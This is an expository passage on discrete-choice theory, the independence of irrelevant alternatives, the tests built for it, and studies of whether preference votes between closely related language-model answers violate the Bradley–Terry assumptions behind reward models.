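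The errors for D′ and D+ both arise because a rater who values detail values it in D, D′ and D+ alike, so the utilities of these answers rise and fall together. The softmax derivation assumes that they vary independently. When a rater compares D+ with C, the taste for detail usually outweighs the fault. When the rater compares D+ with D, that taste cancels out, and a tiny improvement is enough to decide the choice. D′ offers no improvement over D, so the split is 50–50 whether the utilities vary together or independently, and the pairwise data for D′ look regular. Nested models address the problem by letting similar options share part of their noise.

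The failure would not show up in a star design, where raters compare every new response only with C. If D′ and D+ each beat C 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model would fit the results exactly, give the two responses the same score, and predict a 50–50 choice between them. Raters would have to compare the near-copies directly to detect the failure.

The pairwise and menu failures combine when raters choose among C, D and D+. If 90% of the raters who want detail choose D+ and 10% choose D, the actual shares are 40% for C, 6% for D and 54% for D+. Scores that match the comparisons of D and D+ with C predict 25% for C and 37.5% each for D and D+. Scores that match the comparisons of D with C and D+ with D predict about 6% for C, 9% for D and 84% for D+. The second set correctly puts D+ far ahead of D, but it greatly underestimates C's share.

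### Recordings, buses and what Luce had in mind

The economist Gérard Debreu made this criticism in a 1960 review, soon after Luce's book appeared. He imagined someone choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Suppose the listener picks the Debussy 60% of the time against either Beethoven recording, and is indifferent between the two conductors. When all three are available, Luce's condition gives the Debussy a probability of 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%, and the Beethoven recordings the other 57%. The condition therefore implies that adding a second recording of the symphony would make a listener who usually chose Debussy usually choose Beethoven.

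Most textbooks use buses instead of recordings. In the version in *Debreu's choice model*, a traveler can choose between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus appears that is essentially identical to the blue one. The red bus should halve the blue bus's share and leave the car's share unchanged. Steenburgh traces this version to work by Daniel McFadden in 1974. He also lists an example from Luce and Suppes (1965) that has the structure of D+ and that Luce's own model could not handle. A child who can't decide between a pony and a bicycle remains undecided when someone adds a bell to the bicycle, but would always take the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without one.

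Luce's axiom was meant to capture something more reasonable than the claim that a red bus takes passengers from cars. He originally wrote it as a statement about choosing in stages. If N is a smaller menu inside M, then

P(a chosen from M) = P(the choice from M falls in N) × P(a chosen from N).

In words, once a person has narrowed the options to N, they choose as if N had been the whole menu. When all choice probabilities are positive, this is equivalent to the ratio condition. Under this assumption, a researcher can break a large choice into smaller ones, study those separately, and combine the results. Researchers can also use choice frequencies to measure each option's strength v, which is fixed once someone chooses a unit.

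The running example shows where the staged account goes wrong. When raters choose from C, D and D′, 40 of the 70 who pick C or D pick C, or 57%. When all raters choose from just C and D, only 40% pick C. The raters who picked D′ all wanted detail, so excluding them leaves a group with a higher proportion of people who want brevity than the full group has.

The ratio condition is a sensible approximation when, for example, the new option differs about equally from all the old ones. If a third answer were neither especially detailed nor especially brief, and appealed equally to both kinds of rater, it would take about the same fraction of C's share as of D's, as the rule predicts.

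The condition is also reasonable when the scores account for the resemblance between options, so that the remaining noise is independent across them. For example, a model given each rater's preference for brevity or detail could score C very high for raters who want brevity and very low for those who want detail. It would then predict that the 40% who want brevity choose C and that the rest divide evenly between D and D′. The ratio condition would hold within each group, and the pooled shares for C, D and D′ would still be 40%, 30% and 30%.

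### Forecasting ridership on a railway that had not opened

The softmax rule had an impressive practical success with the kind of new option that might be expected to make it fail. In the early 1970s, McFadden's research group used a softmax model, which economists call the multinomial logit, to forecast how many commuters would take the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977) calls the opening an exceptional opportunity to test such models, because researchers could fit them before BART opened and compare their predictions with what people did afterwards.

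McFadden (2002) recounts the project in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*. The group surveyed travelers in 1972 and a larger sample in 1973, then interviewed the same people again in 1975, when trains were running. The table compares the model's forecast of how people would travel to work with how they actually traveled.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Forecast error (points) |
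|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, more than twice the actual share. According to a comment in ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART's planners initially forecast 1975 patronage of 258,500, and the actual figure was 131,400. The official forecast was easy to improve on, however. McFadden describes it as a loose use of gravity models, which estimate travel between zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, with some boosterism added.

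Gravity models had no good way to represent a new railway. McFadden's group instead modeled how individual travelers responded to features of each trip, such as the number of blocks to a bus stop and the waiting time. The researchers used commuters' existing choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, and they could describe BART by the same features before anyone had ridden it. A model with one free score for each existing way of traveling would have had no score for BART. A frozen reward model generalizes in the same way as McFadden's when it scores a new response from its text.

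Individual data also make the implications of proportional substitution less unrealistic. Suppose half of all commuters have a car at hand, and 90% of them drive while 10% take the bus. In the other half, 10% drive and 90% take the bus, so cars and buses each have 50% overall. A new train then attracts 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Within each group it takes the same fraction from cars and buses, as the softmax rule requires. Across the whole population, however, the car share falls from 50% to 43% and the bus share from 50% to 27%, because the train attracts more of the second group, who mostly took the bus. McFadden rejected zone averages partly because they lose this kind of information, including whether a car was available for a particular trip.

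The forecast is weaker evidence for the ratio condition. The model missed the other three shares by between 1.2 and 4.1 percentage points, so the error of only 0.1 points for BART was probably partly luck. McFadden writes that the group was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus.

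The model predicted 2.7 points too many bus passengers and 2.9 points too few people in cars, counting drivers and carpools together. This would happen if BART drew more heavily on buses, its closest substitute, than the logit assumed. Errors in the estimated appeal of walking or waiting could also cause it, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

A standard reward model has more detailed information about a new response than McFadden's group had about a railway, because its input includes the response's full text. But its input includes nothing about the rater. Its scores for C and D don't depend on whether the rater wants brevity or detail, so it can't predict that raters who want brevity will still choose C when D′ is added.

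## How proportional substitution is tested

The BART forecast did not show whether the railway took more of its riders from buses than the softmax rule predicts. A cleaner test compares how people choose between the same two options in different menus.

Pairwise votes can test only the product rule and can't provide that comparison. The most direct test uses pairs that form a cycle, such as D against C, D+ against C, and D+ against D.

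| Choices observed | What they can test |
|---|---|
| Pairs, each response compared once | The product rule, but only through features that responses share |
| Pairs that form cycles | The product rule |
| One menu of three or more, the same for everyone | The ratio condition, but only through assumptions about features |
| The same two options in different menus | The ratio condition |

Suppose 1,000 raters each choose one response from C, D and D′, and 400 pick C, 300 pick D and 300 pick D′. A softmax model with one free score per response fits these counts perfectly. If an analyst drops D′ and the 300 raters who chose it, the odds of C over D are still 400 to 300, so refitting doesn't change either score. The analyst can't tell from these data that D would beat C by 60 to 40 if D′ had never been offered.

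### Refitting the model on a smaller menu

Economists often have only this kind of data, from surveys in which everyone faced the same options. Jerry Hausman, working with McFadden, developed a three-step test that can use such data when the scores depend on features. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (1981) describes the test, and *Econometrica* published the final version in 1984.

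1. Fit the softmax model to everyone's choices from the full menu M, with each score a weighted sum of features. Call the estimated weights θ(M).
2. Drop one or more options, discard the people who chose them, and refit the model on the smaller menu N. Call the new weights θ(N).
3. Compare the weights that both fits can estimate.

If the ratio condition holds, people who chose from N inside the larger menu chose as if N had been the whole menu, so the two sets of weights should differ only by chance. The statistic is

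T = (θ(N) − θ(M))ᵀ [cov θ(N) − cov θ(M)]⁻¹ (θ(N) − θ(M)),

where cov is the estimated covariance matrix of the weights. With a single weight, this is the squared change divided by the difference between the two variances. In large samples T follows a chi-squared distribution, and its degrees of freedom equal the rank of the matrix in brackets, which is normally the number of weights compared. The full menu must have at least three options. With only two, as *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) points out, T is always zero and the test never rejects.

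Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they dropped the "no dryer" option, 961 households remained, and the weight on operating cost went from −0.013 to −0.036. T was 20.9 with 6 degrees of freedom, above the 1% threshold of 16.8, so they rejected the softmax model. When they dropped the electric dryer instead, T was 94.1 and the weight on operating cost became positive, which would mean people preferred dryers that cost more to run.

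A rejection may be due to the chosen features rather than the ratio condition. Hausman and McFadden call theirs a joint test of both. Their model used 1975 costs to explain dryers that many households had presumably bought earlier, and an error of that kind could also shift the weights. Statistical Horizons, a firm that teaches statistics, similarly says that when everyone chooses from the same menu, the outcome of any such test depends critically on how the analyst parameterizes the model.

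Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao published an alternative in 1985, which repairs a test that McFadden, Kenneth Train and William Tye had proposed in 1977. The 1977 test measures how much better the refitted weights predict the choices from the smaller menu than the full-menu weights do. But the same people contribute to both fits, which makes the two sets of weights agree too closely, so the test rejects too rarely. Small and Hsiao first split the sample at random into two halves. They fit the full menu on each half and average the two sets of weights, giving the first half a weight of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the second 0.29. They then drop an option from the second half only and refit. The statistic is

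2 × [L(refitted weights) − L(averaged weights)],

where L is the log-likelihood of the remaining choices in the second half. It follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights in the refitted model.

The weighted average corrects for the overlap. Let V(M) be the variance of a weight estimated on half the sample with the full menu, and V(N) the variance with the smaller menu. If the average gives the first half's estimate a share w, the gap between the averaged and refitted weights has variance V(N) + (2w² − 1)V(M). For the test statistic to follow a chi-squared distribution, this variance must equal V(N), which happens at w = 1/√2. Splitting the sample loses some data, and a different random split can change the test result.

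Hausman and McFadden's second approach tests the softmax rule against a specific alternative, the nested logit. This model groups similar options into a nest and adds a dissimilarity parameter λ, which is 1 when the nest makes no difference and falls towards 0 as the options in the nest become copies of each other. The analyst fits the nested model and tests whether λ = 1, with one degree of freedom. With the two dryers in one nest, the estimate of λ was 0.364 with a standard error of 0.123, more than five standard errors below 1. However, an implausible nest of gas dryers and "no dryer" gave an estimate of 0.405 and a far stronger rejection. Rejecting λ = 1 is therefore poor evidence that the analyst has grouped the right options.

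### How reliable the classical tests are

These tests may reject the ratio condition too often when it is true or too rarely when it is false. Hausman and McFadden's own calculations showed little sign of the first problem in a simple case with three options, one feature and 1,000 choices. At the 5% level, their test rejected a true softmax model 5.0% of the time, and one version of the test of λ = 1 did so 5.8% of the time.

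Later simulations were much less favourable. In *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Fry and Harris (1996) found that most tests based on dividing the menu had very poor false-rejection rates and power in small samples. In *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (1998), they ran six tests on sentencing data from British magistrates' courts, and the result depended on the test and even on the variant of it.

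Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, simulated the three most commonly discussed tests and found that the false-rejection rate depended on how the explanatory variables were distributed. They concluded that tests based on a reduced menu are "unsatisfactory for applied work". Their results were consistent with an earlier impression that such tests often reject IIA when the options seem distinct and often fail to reject it when they are close substitutes. If that impression is right, the tests are least useful for near-copies.

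Some of the problems with the Hausman–McFadden test come from how researchers compute it. T should never be negative, but Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found that 16.2% of the values reported in published studies were negative, and that most researchers took a negative value as support for the ratio condition. The usual formula treats the people who chose from the smaller menu as a fixed group, but in a new sample, some of them would have chosen a dropped option and others would have taken their place. Ignoring this can make the estimated variance of the difference negative.

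Vijverberg's corrected version estimates both covariance matrices from the full-menu fit, and its false-rejection rate was close to the nominal rate. When the violation was strong (λ = 0.5) and the smaller menu was correctly chosen (two of the three options), it detected the violation 51% to 71% of the time in a dataset of 1,118 choices about employment, and over 99% of the time with about 7,800 choices. In two synthetic datasets of 1,000 choices, it detected the violation at most 30% of the time. Cheng and Long's verdict therefore probably overstates the problem for the corrected test, but a failure to reject in a small sample is still weak evidence that substitution is proportional.

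### Why a general test needs so many choices

A better formula can't solve the problem completely. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove a limit on every possible "general" test, meaning one that has to detect any violation above a given size, wherever it occurs. The violation might involve only one menu of seventeen options, and the researcher doesn't know which menu.

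The limit depends on d, the total size of all the menus tested. If every menu is tested, d is 5,110 for ten options and more than ten million for twenty. Seshadri and Ugander show that the number of choices needed grows at least roughly like the square root of d, with a correction for how the menus overlap. When every menu is included, the number needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of options, roughly doubling for every two options added. With fewer choices, even the best test does little better than a coin toss against the violation that is hardest for it to detect.

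The proof starts from choices that are evenly split in every menu, then shifts small amounts of probability around cycles of options and menus. The shift around each cycle can go in either direction, independently of the others, so the number of possible violations grows exponentially with the number of cycles. None of them changes the expected number of times each option is chosen, and any one of them is hard to distinguish from chance.

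Limiting the menus reduces the number of choices a test needs. If only pairs matter, the lower bound on that number grows in proportion to the number of options. The Hausman–McFadden test is also limited in scope, since it checks only whether dropping particular options changes the fitted weights. A test for one named near-copy is narrower still. It specifies two menus, the pair of options whose odds should change, and the direction of the change, so the number of choices it needs doesn't depend on how many other responses are in the dataset. However, it can't detect violations anywhere else.

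Luce considered a narrow test of this kind in his 1959 book. It would have compared the odds of people choosing one option over another when they chose from a pair and when they chose from a menu of three. According to Seshadri and Ugander, he roughly calculated that the test would need thousands of choices.

### A three-option test for near-copies

Bakshi and colleagues designed a version for answers from language models. It involves four responses to the same prompt: S1, its near-copy S2, an outsider T, and an unrelated response U that is as strong as S2. Raters choose from {S1, S2, T} and from {S1, U, T}, and the test statistic is

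δ = ln[P(T)/P(S1)] in {S1, S2, T} − ln[P(T)/P(S1)] in {S1, U, T}.

Under the ratio condition, δ = 0. If adding S2 to the menu draws choices mainly from S1, the odds of T over S1 rise and δ is positive.

In the running example, let S1 be D, S2 be D′ and T be C. With D′ on the menu, C gets 40% and D gets 30%, so the odds of C over D are 4/3. Suppose U appeals equally to raters who want detail and raters who want brevity, so it takes the same fraction of C's share as of D's. The odds of C over D in the second menu are then 40 to 60, or 2/3, and δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

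For D+, the value of δ depends on which copy is labelled S1. If S1 is the old answer, D, adding D+ cuts its share to 6% while C keeps 40%, and δ = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If S1 is D+ and the near-copy is D, the shares are 40% for C and 54% for D+, and δ is only 0.11. An inferior copy takes few choices from the other responses, so adding it barely changes the odds. A test of how a new version affects an old one should therefore use the old one as S1.

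Comparing two menus of three answers, rather than a menu of three with a pair, keeps the amount of reading and the number of positions the same. Raters may still favour whichever answer comes first, so Bakshi and colleagues showed each menu in three orders, rotating the answers so that each appeared once in every position, and pooled the choices.

Rotation doesn't remove the effect of choices that ignore content, so U has to match S2 in strength. Suppose 10% of choices are random and the other 90% are careful, with T chosen twice as often as S1 in every menu, which satisfies the ratio condition. If the third option is strong and takes 70% of the careful choices, T gets 21.3% of all choices and S1 gets 12.3%. If it is weak and takes 10%, they get 57.3% and 30.3%. The log-odds of T over S1 are 0.55 in the first menu and 0.64 in the second. A strong S2 and a weak U would therefore produce a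 δ of −0.09 without any violation of the ratio condition. If S1 were instead twice as popular as T, the error would be +0.09 and would look like a near-copy effect.

Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges, which let them choose the menus. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and S1 and S2 came from two versions or two sizes of one model. For the matched U, they used a third developer's model, choosing the one whose score in pairwise comparisons was closest to S2's. To check the matching, they also ran the test with a randomly chosen U.

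### Choices pooled over prompts

A positive δ can also arise from averaging over different prompts, even if the ratio condition holds on every one of them. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. S1 and S2 are each three times as strong as T on the first prompt and a third as strong as T on the second. U is as strong as T on both. Averaged over the prompts, every pair among the four splits 50–50, including U and S2.

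| | S1, with S2 on the menu | T, with S2 on the menu | S1, with U on the menu | T, with U on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 42.9% | 14.3% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Second prompt | 20.0% | 60.0% | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| Average | 31.4% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 31.4% |

The odds of T over S1 are 1/3 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, whichever menu raters see. But when the shares are averaged across prompts, the odds are 1.18 with S2 on the menu and 0.85 with U, so the pooled δ is 0.33. S2 takes more choices from S1 in total only because it is strongest on the prompt where S1 gets most of its choices.

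Whether this counts as a failure depends on what is being scored. A leaderboard pools prompts, so the shift is an error in its predicted shares. A reward model can score S1 differently on the two prompts and predict every share in the table correctly, so the relevant δ for reward models is the one within prompts. Differences between raters, however, cause a shift even on a single prompt.

To estimate δ within prompts, Bakshi and colleagues used the Mantel–Haenszel method, which combines evidence from many small groups without pooling them first. For prompt i, let t and s be the numbers of choices for T and S1 when S2 is on the menu, let t′ and s′ be the same numbers when U is, and let m be the total of the four. The combined odds ratio is

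(sum over prompts of t · s′/m) / (sum over prompts of s · t′/m),

and its logarithm estimates δ. For the two prompts above, the expected counts give exactly zero. The method can use only prompts on which at least some choices differ, since a prompt where everyone picks T in both menus adds nothing to either sum. It therefore tends to be less precise than the pooled estimate, and a value near zero may be inconclusive.

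### How many choices the test needs

When N raters choose independently from a menu, the estimated log-odds of T over S1 have a variance of about 1/(N · P(T)) + 1/(N · P(S1)). With shares near one third, that is 6/N, and the difference between two such menus has a variance of 12/N. To detect a given δ with 80% power at the 5% level, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Therefore

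N = 12 × (2.80/δ)² ≈ 94/δ² choices per menu.

| Effect | δ | Choices needed per menu |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rewording (D′) | 0.69 | about 200 |
| Moderate shift | 0.30 | about 1,050 |
| Small shift | 0.10 | about 9,400 |

The actual shares in the D′ example are not all one third, but using them changes the first figure only slightly, to 204. The approximation is worse when T or S1 is unpopular. If S1 gets 5% of the choices in both menus, it contributes 40/N to the variance instead of 6/N, so a near-copy of a weak response takes many more choices to test.

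Repeated choices on the same prompt give less information than independent ones, because a good answer to that prompt tends to win every time. Bakshi and colleagues used four judges, 200 prompts, 16 combinations of S1, S2 and T, and three orders, which makes 38,400 choices for the menus with a near-copy. If these choices were independent and the shares were near one third, the 95% interval for the average δ would be about 0.07 wide. The researchers resampled whole prompts to allow for the dependence, and their interval was 0.11 wide. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add prompts than to add judgments of the same ones.

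### Checking pairs through shared opponents

One way to test the product rule with pairwise data is to compare the direct result between two options with the result implied by their results against the same opponents. Suppose a new version of a model beats an opponent 70% of the time and the old version beats it 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405, so the product rule implies log-odds of 0.442 for new over old, or a win rate of 61%. If the new version actually wins 65% of direct contests, the log-odds are 0.619, which is 1.4 times the implied value.

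A single pair rarely has enough votes to make such a discrepancy convincing. With 1,000 votes per pair and five shared opponents, the difference between direct and implied log-odds has a standard error of about 0.075, so the discrepancy of 0.18 would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero. With 100 votes per pair, the same discrepancy could easily arise by chance.

Bakshi and colleagues therefore combined many pairs. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, they averaged the implied log-odds over those opponents, giving more weight to more precise estimates. They then plotted direct log-odds against implied log-odds and fitted a line through the origin. Under the product rule, the slope should be 1. If it is above 1 for near-copies, voters separate them more decisively than their records against other models imply. The direct and implied figures use different votes, so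 random error in one does not carry over to the other.

Noise in the implied log-odds pulls the slope towards zero, which can hide a real effect. Unrelated pairs from the same dataset provide a reference for this bias. A false effect can appear if the voters or models change between the direct and indirect contests. Calculating the direct and implied log-odds from votes cast in the same week reduces this risk.

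## Evidence from votes on language-model answers

Meta's Llama 3 language models include one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On Chatbot Arena, voters preferred the larger model's answer in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct contests in which they picked a winner. The two models' results against the same opponents imply a rate of 60.3%. In log-odds, the direct result is 1.45 times the implied one. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the direct figure is about half a percentage point.

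Bakshi and colleagues, who report this case, found the same pattern across many related models. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint from November 2026, and the votes are observational, since the site chose which models to pair. The researchers also scored whole models rather than single answers, so the results matter for reward models only if whatever makes these votes lopsided also affects votes between answers to a single prompt.

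### Votes between related models

The main dataset contains 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before using any votes, the researchers labeled every pair of models from public names and documentation. A pair could be two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two generations from one lab, or unrelated. They then estimated a decisiveness multiplier k for each kind of pair:

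log-odds of i over j = k · (s(i) − s(j)),

where s is a model's score and k is 1 for unrelated pairs. Under the product rule, k would be 1 for related pairs too. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%.

| Relation | Example | Pairs in 2024 | k in 2024 (95% interval) | k in 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
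| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Generations from one lab | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

These estimates exclude ties and use only pairs with at least 50 remaining votes. In 2024, k is higher for more closely related models, as expected if near-copies are the cause. Removing any one family of models leaves k for versions between 1.34 and 1.43. The comparison through shared opponents, which doesn't require fitting k, gives similar results. The slope of direct log-odds on implied log-odds is 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for generations from the same lab.

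The 2025 columns come from a later release with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. This replication is weaker because each interval includes 1 or nearly does. With a lower cut-off of 30 votes per pair, a joint test rejects the hypothesis that k = 1 for all three relations (p = 0.004). The two releases are statistically consistent, but the newer one is too small to show that the multipliers stayed the same.

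Plain Bradley–Terry scores are less wrong than a k of 1.37 might suggest, partly because most related pairs have only their lab in common and votes between related models also influence the scores. On 2024 votes held out from fitting, the true log-odds between related models were about 9% larger than the scores predicted.

The multipliers are also far smaller than D+ would need. D and D+ get equal scores from their results against C, and multiplying a gap of zero can't produce a 90–10 preference. Even if D+ beat C 61% of the time instead of 60%, k would have to be about 53. Two versions of a language model evidently differ in much more than one small fault.

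### Ties, timing and prompts

Voters declare a tie in 44% of contests between versions and 43% between sizes, but in only 35% between unrelated models. The value of k therefore depends on how ties are counted. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, k falls to 1.19 for versions, 1.10 for sizes and 1.06 for generations from one lab.

The different tie rates explain nearly all of the fall for versions and sizes. When the odds are near even, counting ties as half wins multiplies the log-odds by roughly the share of votes that aren't ties. That share is 56% for versions and 65% for unrelated pairs, so the difference in ties would lower 1.37 to about 1.18 (1.37 × 0.56/0.65). A model that estimates tie rates separately gives 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. Earlier work on Arena supports using separate rates. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024)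 found that standard models with a single tie parameter predicted ties with errors above 10%.

Raters who supply reward-model data often have to choose one response even when they see no difference. If they pick at random in those cases, their choices resemble ties counted as half wins, and the smaller multipliers are the better guide to such data.

The results could also be affected by which models are compared and when. According to Bakshi and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented uneven sampling and private testing on Arena. Arena also shows a new model heavily after its launch, often against its predecessor, so a change in the voters over time could look like decisiveness. Giving each model a separate score every week barely changes the multipliers (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13). Dropping each model's first four weeks raises the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models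 that launched within 14 days of each other have a k of 0.99, so launching at about the same time doesn't produce the effect.

MultiPref, a smaller dataset, avoids the selection problem because its designers compared every pair of six models about 500 times. The estimated k is 1.47 for two sizes of the same model and 1.11 for models from the same lab. Each estimate comes from only one or two pairs of models, and both intervals include 1.

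Prompts are the most important concern for reward models, because pooling them can produce a multiplier even if every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose S1 scores 0.2 above its relative S2 on every prompt. An outsider, T, is as good as S2 on average, but S2 beats T 76% of the time on half the prompts and 24% on the other half, perhaps because S2's family is good at coding. Pooled over prompts, the log-odds of S1 over S2 are 0.2, but the difference between their log-odds against T is only 0.146. The ratio is 1.37, the same as the multiplier for versions. A reward model would avoid this problem because it scores answers prompt by prompt.

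To test this explanation, the researchers sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a score for each topic. If differences between topics caused the effect, k should have fallen towards 1. In the 2025 release it rose instead, to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for generations from one lab, although the figure for versions is based on only nine pairs. This is evidence against a simple coding-versus-writing explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences within a topic, such as two coding prompts that suit different families. These votes can't be used to test the effect within single prompts, because each Arena prompt normally receives only one vote.

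### Similar wording and similar meaning

A reward model receives text rather than family names, so it matters whether the answers themselves predict k. Bakshi and colleagues measured similarity of wording by comparing how often two answers use each word, with more weight on rare words. They measured similarity of style by comparing length and formatting, such as headings and bulleted lists, and similarity of meaning by comparing embeddings. They averaged each measure over all contests between each pair of models.

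The table shows how much each measure improves the fit over the plain Bradley–Terry model, as a likelihood-ratio statistic (larger is better). Family labels use three parameters, and the other measures use one each.

| Predictor of k | 2024 release (481 pairs) | 2025 release (981 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Family labels | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| Similar wording | 9.6 | 66.9 |
| Similar style | 14.1 | 38.1 |
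| Similar meaning (opening of the answer) | 2.2 | 26.8 |

In both releases, similarity in wording and style predicts decisiveness better than similarity in meaning does. A possible reason is that two answers with the same content can still differ in length and layout, and voters split when they disagree about layout. When the wording and layout also match, the answers differ mainly in quality. Votes are less decisive when the two answers differ greatly in length, which is consistent with this explanation.

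Results from the 2024 and 2025 releases differ on whether similarity accounts for the whole family effect. Once the model includes wording, adding family labels improves the fit by only 0.8 in the 2025 data but by 7.9 in the 2024 data. This difference remains when the 2025 data are cut to the size of the 2024 data.

Two samples from one policy usually share vocabulary and formatting, so these results suggest that votes between them might be unusually decisive. But the similarity scores are averages for pairs of models, so they don't show that voters are more decisive when two particular answers are alike. Models that often receive coding prompts, for example, would write similar answers for that reason alone. The researchers also developed the similarity measures on the same data, so the ranking of the measures needs to be confirmed on new votes.

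### Menus of three answers

Bakshi and colleagues tested the menu premise with four language models as judges. The table compares their statistic δ, pooled over the 200 prompts, with δ estimated within prompts. Both columns use control answers matched for strength. A positive δ means that a near-copy takes choices mainly from the answer it copies.

| Judge | δ pooled over prompts (95% interval) | δ within prompts (95% interval) |
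|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Mean of the four | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

The pooled shift is real but small. If three answers would otherwise each get a third of the choices, a δ of 0.10 gives the outsider 35.0% and the twin 31.7%. By comparison, an exact rewording, D′, produced a δ of 0.69 in the running example.

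Part of the pooled shift probably comes from differences between prompts. Related models tended to do well on the same prompts. The correlation between their win rates across prompts was 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. The relevant column for reward models is therefore δ within prompts, which shows a clear violation of the ratio condition for only two of the four judges.

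The shift on a single prompt could be larger for human raters, because they disagree about matters such as brevity and detail. The analysis computes δ separately for each language-model judge, which is effectively a single rater, so disagreement between raters can't contribute.

PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, includes such disagreement. In it, 1,396 people wrote prompts, saw up to four answers on one screen, and rated each from 1 to 100. If the top-rated answer counts as the choice, adding another version of a model raises the log-odds that people choose an outside model over the original by 0.17, but the interval (−0.06 to 0.39) includes zero. Only one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, shows a clear shift, of 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). The estimates are close to zero when the added model is another size of the original or another model from the same lab. These estimates pool choices across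 people and prompts, so even the Claude result might not hold on a single prompt.

Older choice data are also mixed. *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) tested the ratio condition on a variety of datasets and found violations. Its applications included clicks on Japanese restaurants, the next genre people played on a music site, and ways of traveling. In a 2017 talk, *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, Tomkins answered "Sometimes yes, sometimes no" to the question of whether the condition holds.

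*Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) reanalyzes eight standard choice datasets and tests 111 ways of grouping the options. In 35 of the groupings, options in the same group competed more closely than the softmax rule allows. In the other 76, they competed less closely than the rule predicts, and the best fit was the softmax rule itself. These counts aren't violation rates, because many of the groupings were never plausible, but they show that calling some options similar isn't enough to predict how people substitute between them.

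The choice of menus also matters, because random menus may rarely contain close substitutes. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) uses two datasets built from the same items, one with menus designed to provoke IIA violations and one with random menus. The same design would suit a study of language-model answers.

### Two samples from one policy

The most direct evidence about reward models comes from human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, which Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 177,467 of these comparisons. They gave each summary its own quality and estimated k from all the comparisons between that summary and others of the same post. Two samples from one policy therefore get separate scores, as they would from a reward model. The reference, with k = 1, is a comparison between a human-written summary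 and a model's.

For two samples from one policy, the estimate of k was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24). Even if accurate, this is a modest effect, since it changes a predicted 60% to 62%. When the researchers fit the splits separately, k was 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) in the training split and 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18) in the validation splits, and both intervals include 1. The combined estimate is higher than both separate estimates, so some difference between the splits may have inflated it.

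Other checks raise further doubts. Among pairs of model-written summaries, k fell as the summaries became more similar in meaning, the opposite of the Arena result. A more precise version of the calculation raised k for summaries from two different model families to 1.15, almost the same as for two samples from one policy. When the researchers simulated choices with a known k, their estimates of log k were off by up to 0.08, about half the size of the estimated effect. They call the test inconclusive, which seems right. It doesn't settle whether a standard reward model makes the odds between two samples from one policy too close to even.

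### Why votes between relatives are more decisive

Shared noise is the classical explanation, and it needs no flaw in the voters. Suppose the noise in each answer's utility is normal with variance σ², and the noise terms of two answers have correlation ρ. The difference between the utilities then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). As ρ rises, this variance shrinks and the better answer wins more reliably. Relative to unrelated pairs with correlation ρ₀,

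k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

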